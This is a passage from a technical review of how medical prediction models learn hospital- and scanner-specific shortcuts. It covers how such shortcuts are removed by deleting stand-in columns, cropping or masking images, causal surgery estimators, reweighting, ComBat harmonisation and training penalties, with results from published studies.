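A model that knows only whether the lactate cell is blank has an AUC of 0.70, so it keeps four fifths of the advantage over chance that comes from knowing the hospital. If a new hospital measures lactate in everyone, the model will treat all its patients as if they probably came from hospital A.

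Several weak stand-ins can do the same. Suppose three columns each independently point to the right hospital 80% of the time. Together they give an AUC of 0.72. Deleting one leaves an AUC of 0.70, and deleting two still leaves 0.65. Free text may contain hundreds of such clues. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an acronym typical of one hospital's clinical notes.

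To find columns that stand in for the site, the team can train a second model to predict the site from the remaining columns and see which ones it uses. Some of those columns should stay. For example, age may identify a hospital with older patients, but if age also affects the disease, removing it can make the predictors unstable. The team has to use the causal graph to decide whether a column reflects the patients or the record-keeping. They can sometimes repair a column instead of deleting it, for example by replacing local ward codes with ward types that every hospital has.

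Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, show how much it costs to exclude too many columns. They predicted deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals from 17 real predictors and one simulated one, the time of day of laboratory tests. They linked morning tests with death at Hospital 1, made the timing irrelevant at Hospital 2 and linked night tests with death at Hospital 3. An algorithm then drew a partial causal graph from the pooled data, in which the hospital might directly affect 12 variables. The researchers trained three models at Hospital 1, with these median AUCs:

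| Differences between hospitals that the model guards against | Predictors used | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Test time and type of admission | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All 12 possible differences | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guarding against two differences lowered the model's performance by 0.05 at the training hospital and raised it by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two. Guarding against all 12 made the model worse than the unprotected one at all three hospitals, even Hospital 3, where the simulated shortcut was reversed. The gains might be smaller in practice, since the researchers planted the shortcut and used data from all three hospitals to draw the graph. The loss from excluding everything that might differ is large enough to be a serious concern.

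### Marks on images

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the effect of ink on a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. It compared photographs of the same 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly classified | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
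| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink caused about 41 extra false alarms among the 107 moles, and cropping removed nearly all the false alarms. The network also did better on cropped images than on images that never had ink, so cropping must have helped in some other way, perhaps by enlarging the lesion or removing other distractions. The researchers cropped the images only when testing a finished network. Cropping before training would stop a network from learning about the ink.

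A network that has learned a mark may rely on it almost entirely. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) added watermarks to chest X-rays so that the mark matched the diagnosis. A conventional network trained on these images had an AUC of 0.992 on new images with matching marks and 0.012 when the marks were reversed.

Cropping works well for marks at the edge of an image, such as hospital watermarks and the metal tokens that show left and right. It cannot remove a signature that a scanner leaves across the whole image, and it leaves the patient's position visible.

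Masking goes further by blacking out everything except the organ of interest. But the mask's outline still shows the organ's size, shape and position. If one department X-rays its patients lying down and another standing up, the outline of the lungs may reveal the department. Outlines could also differ between sites that use different segmentation software to draw the masks.

*Mask of Truth* compared exact outlines with plain rectangles, which hide the shape. In one experiment, networks were trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

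| Visible part of the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

In both comparisons, predictions scored 0.14 higher with an exact mask than with a rectangular one. Part of that difference may come from the extra tissue that a rectangle includes or hides, and the dataset had only 1,345 images, but the results fit the idea that the outline itself is informative. For glaucoma, the outline may be a real sign of disease, since doctors look at the optic disc's structure.

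The result was more worrying for chest X-rays, where networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia with a rectangle over the lungs. Simple models based on birth year, sex and the projection of the X-ray reached only 0.72 and 0.60. Some real signs of disease lie outside the lungs, so shortcuts need not explain the whole difference, but the area outside the rectangle clearly contains a lot of information that a mask could remove.

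Lung masks can also remove signs of disease. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) found that standard masks leave out substantial parts of the lungs hidden behind other structures, a result similar to a 1990s estimate of about a quarter of lung volume. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) therefore widens each mask to include neighbouring tissue, which may let some clues to an image's source back in. Some can remain even without widening. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) suggests that differences between its source databases still had a slight influence on its classifier after masking.

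Inpainting replaces a mark with generated tissue that matches its surroundings. It suits marks that lie across the anatomy, where cropping would remove too much. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Santos, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and found that current image generators produce anatomically plausible results. But plausible tissue may differ from the patient's own, and a generator could paint healthy skin or lung over a small lesion.

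Part of the mark may also remain after removal. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses inpainting to remove arrows, circles and boxes from medical images. For repeat attempts, it adds instructions for the image editor to remove leftover arrowheads, dots, faint "ghost strokes" and the soft halo around each line. A network can learn such remnants even if people overlook them.

If the team removes a mark only from one hospital's images, the black rectangle or smooth patch left in its place still identifies the hospital. The team should therefore edit every image in the same way, including images that never had a mark and those the model receives once it is in use.

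### The surgery estimator

A prescription is harder than a watermark to remove without losing useful information, because it can help a model interpret other predictors. In the aspirin example, aspirin is an unreliable predictor of lung cancer because hospitals differ in how they prescribe it to smokers and nobody has recorded who smokes. But a model still needs data on who takes aspirin to interpret an absence of chest pain.

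The surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues lets a model use aspirin to interpret chest pain, but not as a clue to cancer in its own right. It has five steps:

1. List the variables that the site node S points to. Here the only one is aspirin.
2. Cut every arrow into those variables, which here means S → aspirin and smoking → aspirin. Keep the arrows out of them, such as aspirin → chest pain.
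3. Write down the risk of the target in the cut graph.
4. Check whether the training data are enough to calculate it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different sets of the other predictors, and keep the version that predicts best for unseen patients from the training site.

Cutting the arrows amounts to imagining that somebody had assigned each patient their aspirin use, regardless of smoking. The notation for this is do(aspirin). In the cut graph, aspirin says nothing about cancer until chest pain is known, so the formula is

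P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The sign ∝ means that the results for "cancer" and "no cancer" still have to be scaled to add up to 1. An ordinary model uses almost the same formula, but replaces P(cancer) with P(cancer | aspirin), the one term that depends on the hospital's prescribing habits.

In an invented example, half of all patients smoke, and cancer affects 36% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers, or 20% of patients overall. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain, and aspirin halves both rates. The training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. A second hospital gives it to half of each group, and a third gives it to 10% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers.

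| Patient | Ordinary model, and true risk at the training hospital | Surgery estimator, and true risk at the second hospital | True risk at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| No aspirin, pain | 24% | 50% | 66% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 2% | 6% | 11% |

The ordinary model is right at the training hospital, and the surgery estimator is right at the second. Both are wrong at the third, but the surgery estimator is closer in every row. Its predictions are stable because they do not depend on the training hospital's prescribing habits. The true risks still depend on local habits, so stable predictions are a weaker guarantee than a stable set provides. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimator has the smallest possible worst-case error in two kinds of graph, but the aspirin graph is neither kind.

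If S also points to the target, no set of predictors is stable, but the estimator can still use effects of the target. It also cuts the arrows into cancer, which removes P(cancer) from the formula and leaves only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). After scaling to a probability, this treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand. In this example, a patient with pain would get a risk of 80%, but the correct figure at the second hospital is 50%. The team can correct the estimate if it knows the local disease rate.

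### When the formula can be calculated

Step 4 can fail because of unmeasured causes. If donepezil slows dementia and doctors prescribe it according to unmeasured brain damage, the training data mix the drug's effect with the effect of the damage, and no formula can separate them. The ID algorithm determines from the graph whether such a formula exists and, if so, finds it. Subbaswamy and colleagues run it for every subset of the remaining predictors, which soon becomes slow because each extra predictor doubles the number of subsets.

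Sometimes a formula exists even though no set of predictors is stable. For example, hospitals may differ in the dose of a drug they give, while the dose affects the outcome only through the level of the drug in the blood:

S → dose → blood level → outcome

dose ← unmeasured severity → outcome

Without any predictors, the first path is open. Using the dose or the blood level opens a path from S through severity. The surgery estimator avoids both problems by averaging over the doses in the training data:

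P(outcome | blood level, do(dose)) = the sum, over all doses, of P(outcome | dose, blood level) × P(dose)

The result no longer depends on the patient's own dose. The calculation needs training patients who had the same blood level but different doses, because otherwise there is nothing to average.

### How well surgery worked

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested the surgery estimator on simulated data from the aspirin graph, with continuous variables. They varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use and ran the simulation 500 times, with 100 test settings per run. Ordinary regression predicted best near the training settings, but its error grew quickly as the test settings moved further away, while the surgery estimator's error stayed steady. The third method, which searches data from several settings for a stable set of predictors, should have used none, but it used all of them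 in 70% of the runs. It had 10,000 records from ten settings, while the surgery estimator had 1,000 from one.

However, these tests favoured stability because the training and test data differed more than most real hospitals do. The training strengths came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so most were between −2 and 2, while the test strengths ranged from −100 to 100.

The surgery estimator did less well on real data. The test used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme to predict the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The researchers treated seasons as sites and tested each method on each season of two years. They had to guess the causal graph. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. In the second year, its mean squared error was 44.4 against 46.2 for ordinary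 regression in autumn (season 4), but 54.8 against 47.7 in season 3. Its average error over all eight tests was slightly higher than that of ordinary regression, at 34.7 against 33.9. The estimator is useful when a team trusts its graph and expects large differences between sites, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer it otherwise.

### Subtracting a treatment's effect

*Counterfactual Normalization* describes a simpler way to keep part of a predictor. In its example, a model screens for meningitis, which can lower blood pressure. Beta blockers can also lower it, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe them. The team estimates the drugs' effect and calculates what each patient's blood pressure would have been without them. If beta blockers lower it by 15 points, a treated patient with a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110. The model then uses the adjusted value instead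 of the prescription and the original reading.

The subtraction assumes that a drug's effect does not depend on the patient's other conditions, an assumption the surgery estimator does not need. The subtraction also works only if the team recorded the treatment. In a simulation with two hospitals, an ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.95 at the first to 0.80 at the second, while the adjusted model scored 0.96 and 0.97. Putting the original variables back gave 0.97 and 0.92, so the adjusted value prevents the drop only if the unstable variables are removed. But when the researchers added large errors to the adjusted values, the model that used only those values did worse than the one that also kept the original variables, even at the second hospital.

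They also tested the method on 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had sepsis with a blood disorder. The model used a measure of blood clotting, which several treatments change. To create a shortcut, the researchers randomly discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a sign of sepsis. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, a score more sensitive than the AUC to false alarms when a disease is rare. On similarly biased data, the ordinary model scored 0.45 and the adjusted one 0.38. The adjusted model did better on unbiased data, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.24 for the ordinary model.

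### Reweighting the training data

When a team cannot find or delete all the stand-ins, it can break the link that makes them useful. It gives each training patient the weight

P(outcome) × P(site) ÷ P(outcome and site)

The weight is 0.56 for sick patients and 1.29 for healthy patients at hospital A, and 4.5 for sick patients and 0.82 for healthy patients at hospital B. Both hospitals then have a weighted disease rate of 22.5%, and a blank lactate cell no longer helps to predict the disease. The team needs to know each training patient's site and outcome, but needs no data from the new site. However, the 50 sick patients at B now count as 225, which also magnifies any peculiarities they have. Weighting cannot help if all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another.

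Discarding or duplicating records has much the same effect. Tan and colleagues tested both on three collections of text, two clinical and one of online hate speech. In the training data, the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data they reversed this. Accuracy in the group that each model handled worst, averaged over the three collections, was 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.64 with duplicated records and 0.65 with discarded ones. Fifteen more elaborate methods, including several training penalties, scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Balancing therefore worked best, but on one of the clinical collections it raised the score only from 0.37 to 0.47. Each test had just two sources, and Tan and colleagues warn that balancing becomes much harder with many small categories.

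A different set of weights makes the training data resemble a known deployment setting. Ploddi and colleagues describe the usual formula:

weight = P(predictors at the new site) ÷ P(predictors in training)

If older patients make up 20% of the training data and 60% of the new site, each older patient gets a weight of 3 and each younger one 0.5. Calculating these weights requires predictor values from the new site but no outcomes. With these weights, 1,000 patients give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones.

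The method assumes that patients with the same predictors have the same risk at both sites, and a shortcut breaks that assumption. In the watermark example, the new hospital prints no marks, so every marked image gets a weight of zero. Only hospital B's patients remain, and the model gives a patient with lung opacity a 30% risk, even if the true figure at the new hospital is 67%. The team should remove the mark before calculating the weights. The weights also can't correct for equipment that gives different readings for the same patient, as Butler and colleagues illustrate with their fictional sepsis model.

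If selection into the data created the link, as with asthma among patients admitted for heart failure, the appropriate weight is

weight = 1 ÷ P(selected | the variables that affected selection)

In the sepsis experiment, treated patients without sepsis had a 10% chance of staying in the training data. Weighting each one who remained by 10, and everyone else by 1, would restore the original balance on average. The researchers knew the probability of staying because they had chosen it. A hospital has to estimate the probability of selection from records of the people it did not select, including their outcomes if the outcome affected selection. As in the asthma example, weighting fails if some kinds of patient had no chance of selection.

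| Kind of shortcut | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital column or ward code | Delete it and its stand-ins | Other columns still reveal the site |
| Watermark, side marker or ink | Crop, mask or inpaint every image | The edit leaves a new mark or hides disease |
| Treatment that depends on local habits and an unmeasured cause | Surgery estimator | The graph is wrong, or no formula exists |
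| Measurement altered by a recorded treatment | Counterfactual normalisation | The estimated effect is wrong |
| Many stand-ins, with different outcome rates between sites | Balance site and outcome | A few patients count for too much |
| Link created by selection | Inverse-probability weighting | Nobody has data on those left out |

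## Removing scanner and laboratory traces spread through an image

A site signature is a trace of the scanner, laboratory or image processing that runs through the whole image. It appears in the noise, contrast or compression or, on a tissue slide, in the shade of the stain. Cropping and masking work on marks confined to one part of an image, but they cannot remove a site signature without also removing the signs of disease, because the same pixels carry both.

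The causal graph is still useful. For a typical image it contains

disease → signs of disease → image ← scanner ← S

and often an arrow from S to the disease as well, because sites differ in how many sick patients they see. The graph shows that predictions should depend on the signs of disease and not on the scanner, but another method has to bring this about. Neural networks usually turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predict from that list. Some methods adjust these numbers, some adjust the training data, and others change the training so that the numbers contain less information about the site.

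### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

The best measurements of site signatures come from pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images without diagnoses, and train a small classifier on the representations it produces. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier could identify the centre from the representations with about 93% to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, it identified the centre correctly 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

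De Jong and colleagues also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar representations, and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. This ratio was above 1 for only one model, Virchow2 (1.2), and was 0.74 for Phikon-v2. Neighbours from the same slide add to both counts, so the ratio is a rough guide. When a patch's neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, the researchers also counted how many of the misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre. These neighbours had a different cancer, so they could not be from the same slide. Chance would give 20%, but for Phikon-v2's closest neighbours the figure was over 95%.

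PathoROB, a larger benchmark whose journal version came out in June 2026, has about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of its researchers work, the 20 models tested revealed the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. PathoROB's robustness index considers neighbours with the same diagnosis from another centre and neighbours with another diagnosis from the same centre. The index is the first group's share of the total, so 1 is ideal. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that standardising the stain colours and then adjusting the representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

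Different centres have different patients, so biological differences could help identify a centre. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, ruled this out for scanners by scanning the same tissue sections on five machines. They trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from slides in one bowel cancer trial and tested it on slides from another. With representations from eight foundation models, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 100%. The scanner traces therefore carry over to new patients and new tissue.

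It also affected predictions. Henriksen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether patients would do well or badly, then compared their predictions for pairs of slides from the same patient. The classifiers gave both slides the same prediction in about 80% to 93% of cases, depending on the foundation model.

### Independence given the disease

A representation that is fully independent of the site, so that nobody could guess the site from it, is the wrong goal if the disease is more common at some sites. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have disease rates of 40% and 5%, so opacity appears in 38% of A's images but only 13.5% of B's. Because opacity helps to identify the hospital, a method that enforces full independence will suppress it, even though it is the sign that doctors want the model to use.

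Among sick patients, however, opacity is equally common at both hospitals, and the same is true among healthy patients. A team can therefore require independence given the target:

P(representation | Y, site) = P(representation | Y)

Alternatively, it can balance the disease rates first. If weighting gives both hospitals a disease rate of 22.5%, opacity appears in 25.75% of images at each, so a penalty on site information no longer discourages the use of opacity.

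Both versions assume, like the earlier correction for a new disease rate, that the disease looks the same everywhere. If one hospital receives more severe cases, the penalty will again remove real signs of disease, unless the team also records severity and conditions on it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove information about the centre from a finished representation without bias, because the numbers that encode the centre probably also encode biology.

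### Harmonisation with ComBat

Harmonisation adjusts the measurements from each site so that they become comparable. A widely used method, ComBat, treats each feature separately. As *Lifespan reference curves for harmonizing multi-site regional brain white matter metrics* sets out, it assumes that a patient's measurement is

measurement = α + βC + γ + δe

Here α is the feature's overall average and C stands for covariates whose effects the team wants to preserve, such as age and sex. The site adds a constant γ and multiplies the remaining variation, e, by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates

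harmonised measurement = (measurement − α − βC − γ) ÷ δ + α + βC

The method also uses the other features when estimating γ and δ for a site, which makes the estimates steadier when the site has few patients. It assumes that a site shifts and scales each feature in the same way for all its patients, and that the covariates explain every real difference in averages between sites.

The second assumption fails if disease rates differ between hospitals and disease is not a covariate. Suppose a network gives each X-ray a density score that averages 0 in healthy patients and 10 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients and identical scanners, so there is nothing to correct, but harmonisation still subtracts each hospital's average.

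| Average density score | Hospital A, 40% sick | Hospital B, 5% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients, before | 0 | 0 |
| Sick patients, before | 10 | 10 |
| All patients, before | 4 | 0.5 |
| Healthy patients, after | −4 | −0.5 |
| Sick patients, after | 6 | 9.5 |

Hospital A's average is higher only because more of its patients are sick, so the subtraction removes a real difference in disease as if it were a scanner effect. A sick patient at A now scores 3.5 points lower than an equally sick patient at B, and the score's AUC across both hospitals falls from 0.92 to 0.87. Dividing by each hospital's standard deviation lowers the AUC further, to 0.85, because A's mixture of sick and healthy patients also makes its scores more varied.

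If B's scanner did add 5 points to every image, the AUC before harmonisation would be 0.84. Harmonisation would raise it to 0.85, removing the scanner effect but introducing a different error.

Including the disease as a covariate solves the problem in this training set, because ComBat then compares sick patients with other sick patients and healthy people with other healthy people. Including it doesn't help if all the sick patients come from one site and all the healthy people from another. *Site effects how-to and when*, an overview of methods for brain imaging, notes that variation fully shared by the site and the variable of interest cannot be attributed to either. It adds that ComBat's last step, which puts the covariates' effects back, can make results look more certain than they are.

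ComBat is harder to apply at a new hospital, where patients have no diagnoses yet. If the hospital's average density score is 2, ComBat cannot separate the possibility that 20% of the patients are sick from the possibility that the scanner adds 2 points. The hospital also has to collect a batch of images before ComBat can harmonise any of them.

### Balancing outcome rates

Balancing leaves the signature in the image but makes it useless for predicting the disease, as Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal pneumonia rates shows. The team doesn't need to know what the signature looks like. The weights and their limits are the same as for columns that stand in for the site.

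However, balancing can fail when a feature mixes the disease with the site, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Suppose one measurement rises with both disease and scanner brightness, while another rises with disease but falls with brightness. Adding them in equal parts cancels the scanner's effect. But a model trained on balanced data will give more weight to whichever measurement is less noisy, so some of the scanner's effect stays in the prediction. If most sick patients at a new hospital go to the darker scanner, their predicted risk may be too low.

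Puli and colleagues therefore add a condition. In the balanced data, once the representation is known, knowing the site should add nothing about the disease:

P(Y | representation, site) = P(Y | representation)

The equal sum meets this condition, but neither measurement does on its own. The method searches for the representation most informative about the disease among those that meet the condition.

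### Zheng and Makar's penalty

A penalty adds a cost during training whenever the representation contains information that it shouldn't. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, derive one from a causal graph. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina:

disease → signs of disease → image ← shortcut labels

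The shortcut labels, written V, are recorded facts that affect the image, such as camera quality. In the training data they are also correlated with the disease, perhaps because of where the patients went, but neither causes the other. The labels are available during training and not needed afterwards.

If the disease and V were independent, the only open path between the disease and the image would run through the signs of disease. The best possible predictor would then use only those signs, and its representation would be independent of V as well. The method imitates this situation by giving each patient a weight u, which makes Y and V independent, and penalising any dependence that remains between the representation and V. Training minimises

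the sum, over all patients, of u × loss(h(φ(image)), Y) + α × HSIC(φ(image), V)

Here φ turns the image into a representation, h turns the representation into a prediction, and the loss measures the prediction's error. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other, including dependence that a simple correlation would miss. It works with several labels at once, whether they are categories or quantities. The number α sets the penalty's strength.

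The HSIC penalty has to use the same weights as the loss. In the unweighted data, the disease is correlated with V, so its signs are too, and an unweighted penalty would discourage the model from using them, as in the opacity example.

A hospital may record dozens of labels for each image, and weighting by all of them would be unstable. Zheng and Makar use two tests to choose V. They drop a label if it doesn't help predict the disease once the other labels are known. They keep a remaining label only if the image still depends on it once the disease and the other labels are known. A patient's sugar intake, for example, can cause the disease but probably doesn't change the retina's appearance in any other way, so it can be left out.

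In a test with bird photographs, the researchers recorded 12 labels, two of which marked real shortcuts. The method found exactly those two in all ten runs. On retinal images, they added small black patches that matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. When they reversed this pattern, the AUC was 0.72 with the full method, 0.68 with the weights alone and 0.69 with ordinary training. The reported standard error for the full method was 0.026, so the gain is uncertain. A black patch is also far easier to define than the traces a scanner leaves in an image.

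The guarantee assumes that the overall disease rate stays the same, although Zheng and Makar expect they could extend it. It also requires every combination of disease and shortcut labels to occur in the training data, which becomes harder to satisfy with each label added to V.

### Comparing the penalties

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several penalties under the same conditions. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the shortcut from the main network's representation, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. The other methods split the representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalise some measure of dependence between them.

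Two of the three tasks were medical. One was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans. For the drusen task, the researchers created a shortcut by filtering a narrow band of fine detail out of some images. Like a real scanner signature, this change affects the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. The table shows the AUC when this pattern was reversed, and how often a classifier could guess the shortcut from the part of the representation meant for diagnosis (50% is ideal).

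| Training method | AUC, lungs | AUC, eyes | Shortcut guessed, lungs | Shortcut guessed, eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% |
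| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 88% |

Balancing alone, the simplest method, brought almost all of the improvement on the lung images. Without balancing, the penalty on distance correlation, a general measure of dependence, barely helped on those images, as expected from the argument about opacity. With balancing, that penalty was the most consistent method across all the tasks. The penalty on mutual information did about as well without balancing, so balancing is not always necessary, but training with this penalty took several times as many passes.

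Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, perhaps because the formula Müller and Berens used measures whether the two parts of the representation have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If the two parts were identical, the penalty would be zero on average, even though each could be predicted exactly from the other.

A correlation of 95% is extreme. On the third task, which used handwritten digits, the methods substantially outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation exceeded 85%. None of the shortcuts came from real differences between scanners.

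### The liver audit, with each scanner held out

In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) used 460 liver MRI examinations from three real scanners, on which 38%, 61% and 52% of patients had cirrhosis. They trained on two scanners and tested on the third, repeating this so that each scanner was the unseen one once. Their main score was a C index, the probability that a model ranks the more advanced of two cases higher. They compared only patients from the same scanner, so a model could not raise its score by recognising the machine.

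A neural network with no special protection scored 0.646. Adding an adversarial penalty gave 0.640, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.034 to +0.023. Randomly changing brightness and noise during training to imitate other scanners gave 0.609.

The researchers also took 198 conventional measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture, and applied ComBat to the 184 that varied between patients on every scanner. A classifier could identify the scanner from the measurements with an AUC of 0.995 before ComBat and 0.999 after it. ComBat aligns the average and spread of each measurement but leaves other patterns the classifier could presumably still use, such as the relationships between measurements. The best model using ComBat scored 0.643, no better than the neural network, and the researchers had picked it after seeing the results.

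In a second experiment, on tissue images from four hospitals, a simple adjustment of each hospital's averages and spreads did prevent a linear classifier from identifying the hospital. But the AUC for detecting tumours at an unseen hospital fell from 0.977 to 0.929 with one pathology model and from 0.957 to 0.925 with another. The adjustment may have removed real signs of tumour, as in the density example.

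The audit suggests that less site information does not necessarily mean better predictions elsewhere. Across 13 representations, the ease of identifying the scanner did not reliably predict performance on an unseen scanner. The audit is weaker evidence against penalties in general, because the adversarial penalty did not account for the differing disease rates and the scanner remained easy to identify after all three changes the researchers made to the network (AUCs of 0.857 to 0.928). One scanner supplied only 73 examinations, and the researchers had already used its data to guide the design of the models.

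Pritha and colleagues also found a shortcut they had created themselves. A programming error had cropped 115 of the images to a region outside the liver, which set most of their measurements to zero. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so a model trained on data from those scanners could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. The model's AUC for cirrhosis on that scanner was 0.726 when all three scanners contributed to training, but 0.171 when the third scanner was left out. Correcting the error changed these scores to 0.568 and 0.519, respectively. No expert on scanners could have included this shortcut in a causal graph, because it arose in the researchers' own software.

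### Using the hospital as an instrument

Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, borrow an idea from economics. An instrument is a variable that changes an input but has no other connection with the outcome, which lets researchers separate the input's real effect from a misleading correlation. Here the hospital is the instrument, because it changes how an image looks but does not cause the disease. Since patients do not choose hospitals at random, the method compares only patients of similar age and the same sex. Within each such group, it penalises the model if its average error differs between hospitals:

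average of (Y − prediction) given hospital, age and sex = average of (Y − prediction) given age and sex

This is justified only if, among patients of the same age and sex, the hospital is unrelated to any unrecorded cause of the diagnosis. The paper's own introduction gives a reason to doubt this, since it says that hospitals receive patients according to severity and that specialist hospitals get the complex cases. The method does not adjust for severity in the X-ray experiment.

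If the assumption is false, the method can encourage the shortcut it is supposed to remove. Suppose all the patients at hospitals A and B from the earlier example are the same age and sex, but the disease rate is still 40% at A and 5% at B. A model that uses only opacity predicts an average risk of 30.3% at A and 14.7% at B. It underestimates the risk by 9.7 percentage points at A and overestimates it by 9.7 at B, so the method penalises it. A model that also uses the hospital's mark predicts 40% and 5%, and avoids the penalty.

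A team can partly check the assumption by comparing disease rates between hospitals within each age and sex group. A clear difference means the method is unsafe. The assumption would also fail if hospitals used different labelling rules, because the hospital would then directly affect the recorded diagnosis.

Bai and colleagues still report better results than ordinary training. On chest X-rays from three collections, testing on each in turn, the average AUC rose from 0.801 to 0.842. On tissue slides, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 55.2% to 70.5%. But a control version labelled "Random Z" (Z is the paper's symbol for the hospital) reached 0.825 and 66.9%. The control therefore achieved more than half of the improvement on the X-rays and about three quarters on the slides, which suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on how patients came to each hospital.

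### Scanning the same tissue more than once

All these methods must separate differences between scanners from differences between patients. Scanning the same tissue on several machines avoids the problem, because the disease is identical in every scan. Henriksen and colleagues added two penalties to the training of their classifiers. The first pulls together the representations of the same spot on different scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. The second penalises differences between the final predictions for the same spot. Neither penalty can discourage a classifier from using a sign of disease just because it is more common at one hospital.

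Predictions for two slides from the same patient then agreed in over 95% of cases for six of the eight foundation models. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC rose with all eight models, for example from 0.64 to 0.73 with Virchow2. The penalty needs tuning, because a model that gives every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent. Accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, and the best strength varied widely between models and tasks.

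*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the idea to the foundation models themselves, so that later users don't need repeat scans. Its method, SPECTRA, uses tissue prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. The model is given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and must pick out the patch showing the same spot from 900 patches with another combination. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot use the signature to find the match.

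PathoROB's robustness index rose for all seven models tested, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Virchow2. The researchers also used this index to choose which version of each model to keep, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. On 38 classification tasks not used for that choice, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

Results on one set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection, got worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. Each sample's source code in this collection corresponds to one hospital and one cancer type, so a model that recognises the source can infer the cancer. Results may therefore have fallen because the models could no longer use this shortcut. The training could also have lowered results by teaching the models to ignore real biological differences between patches with different stains,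 since these patches came from neighbouring slices of tissue.

The paper does not settle the question, but another of its results favours the first explanation. PathoROB includes images from the same collection, selected so that the hospital does not predict the cancer type. On these images, the models' accuracy changed by only −1.5 to +0.9 percentage points, although the share of neighbouring patches with the same diagnosis fell by 1 to 3 points for every model.

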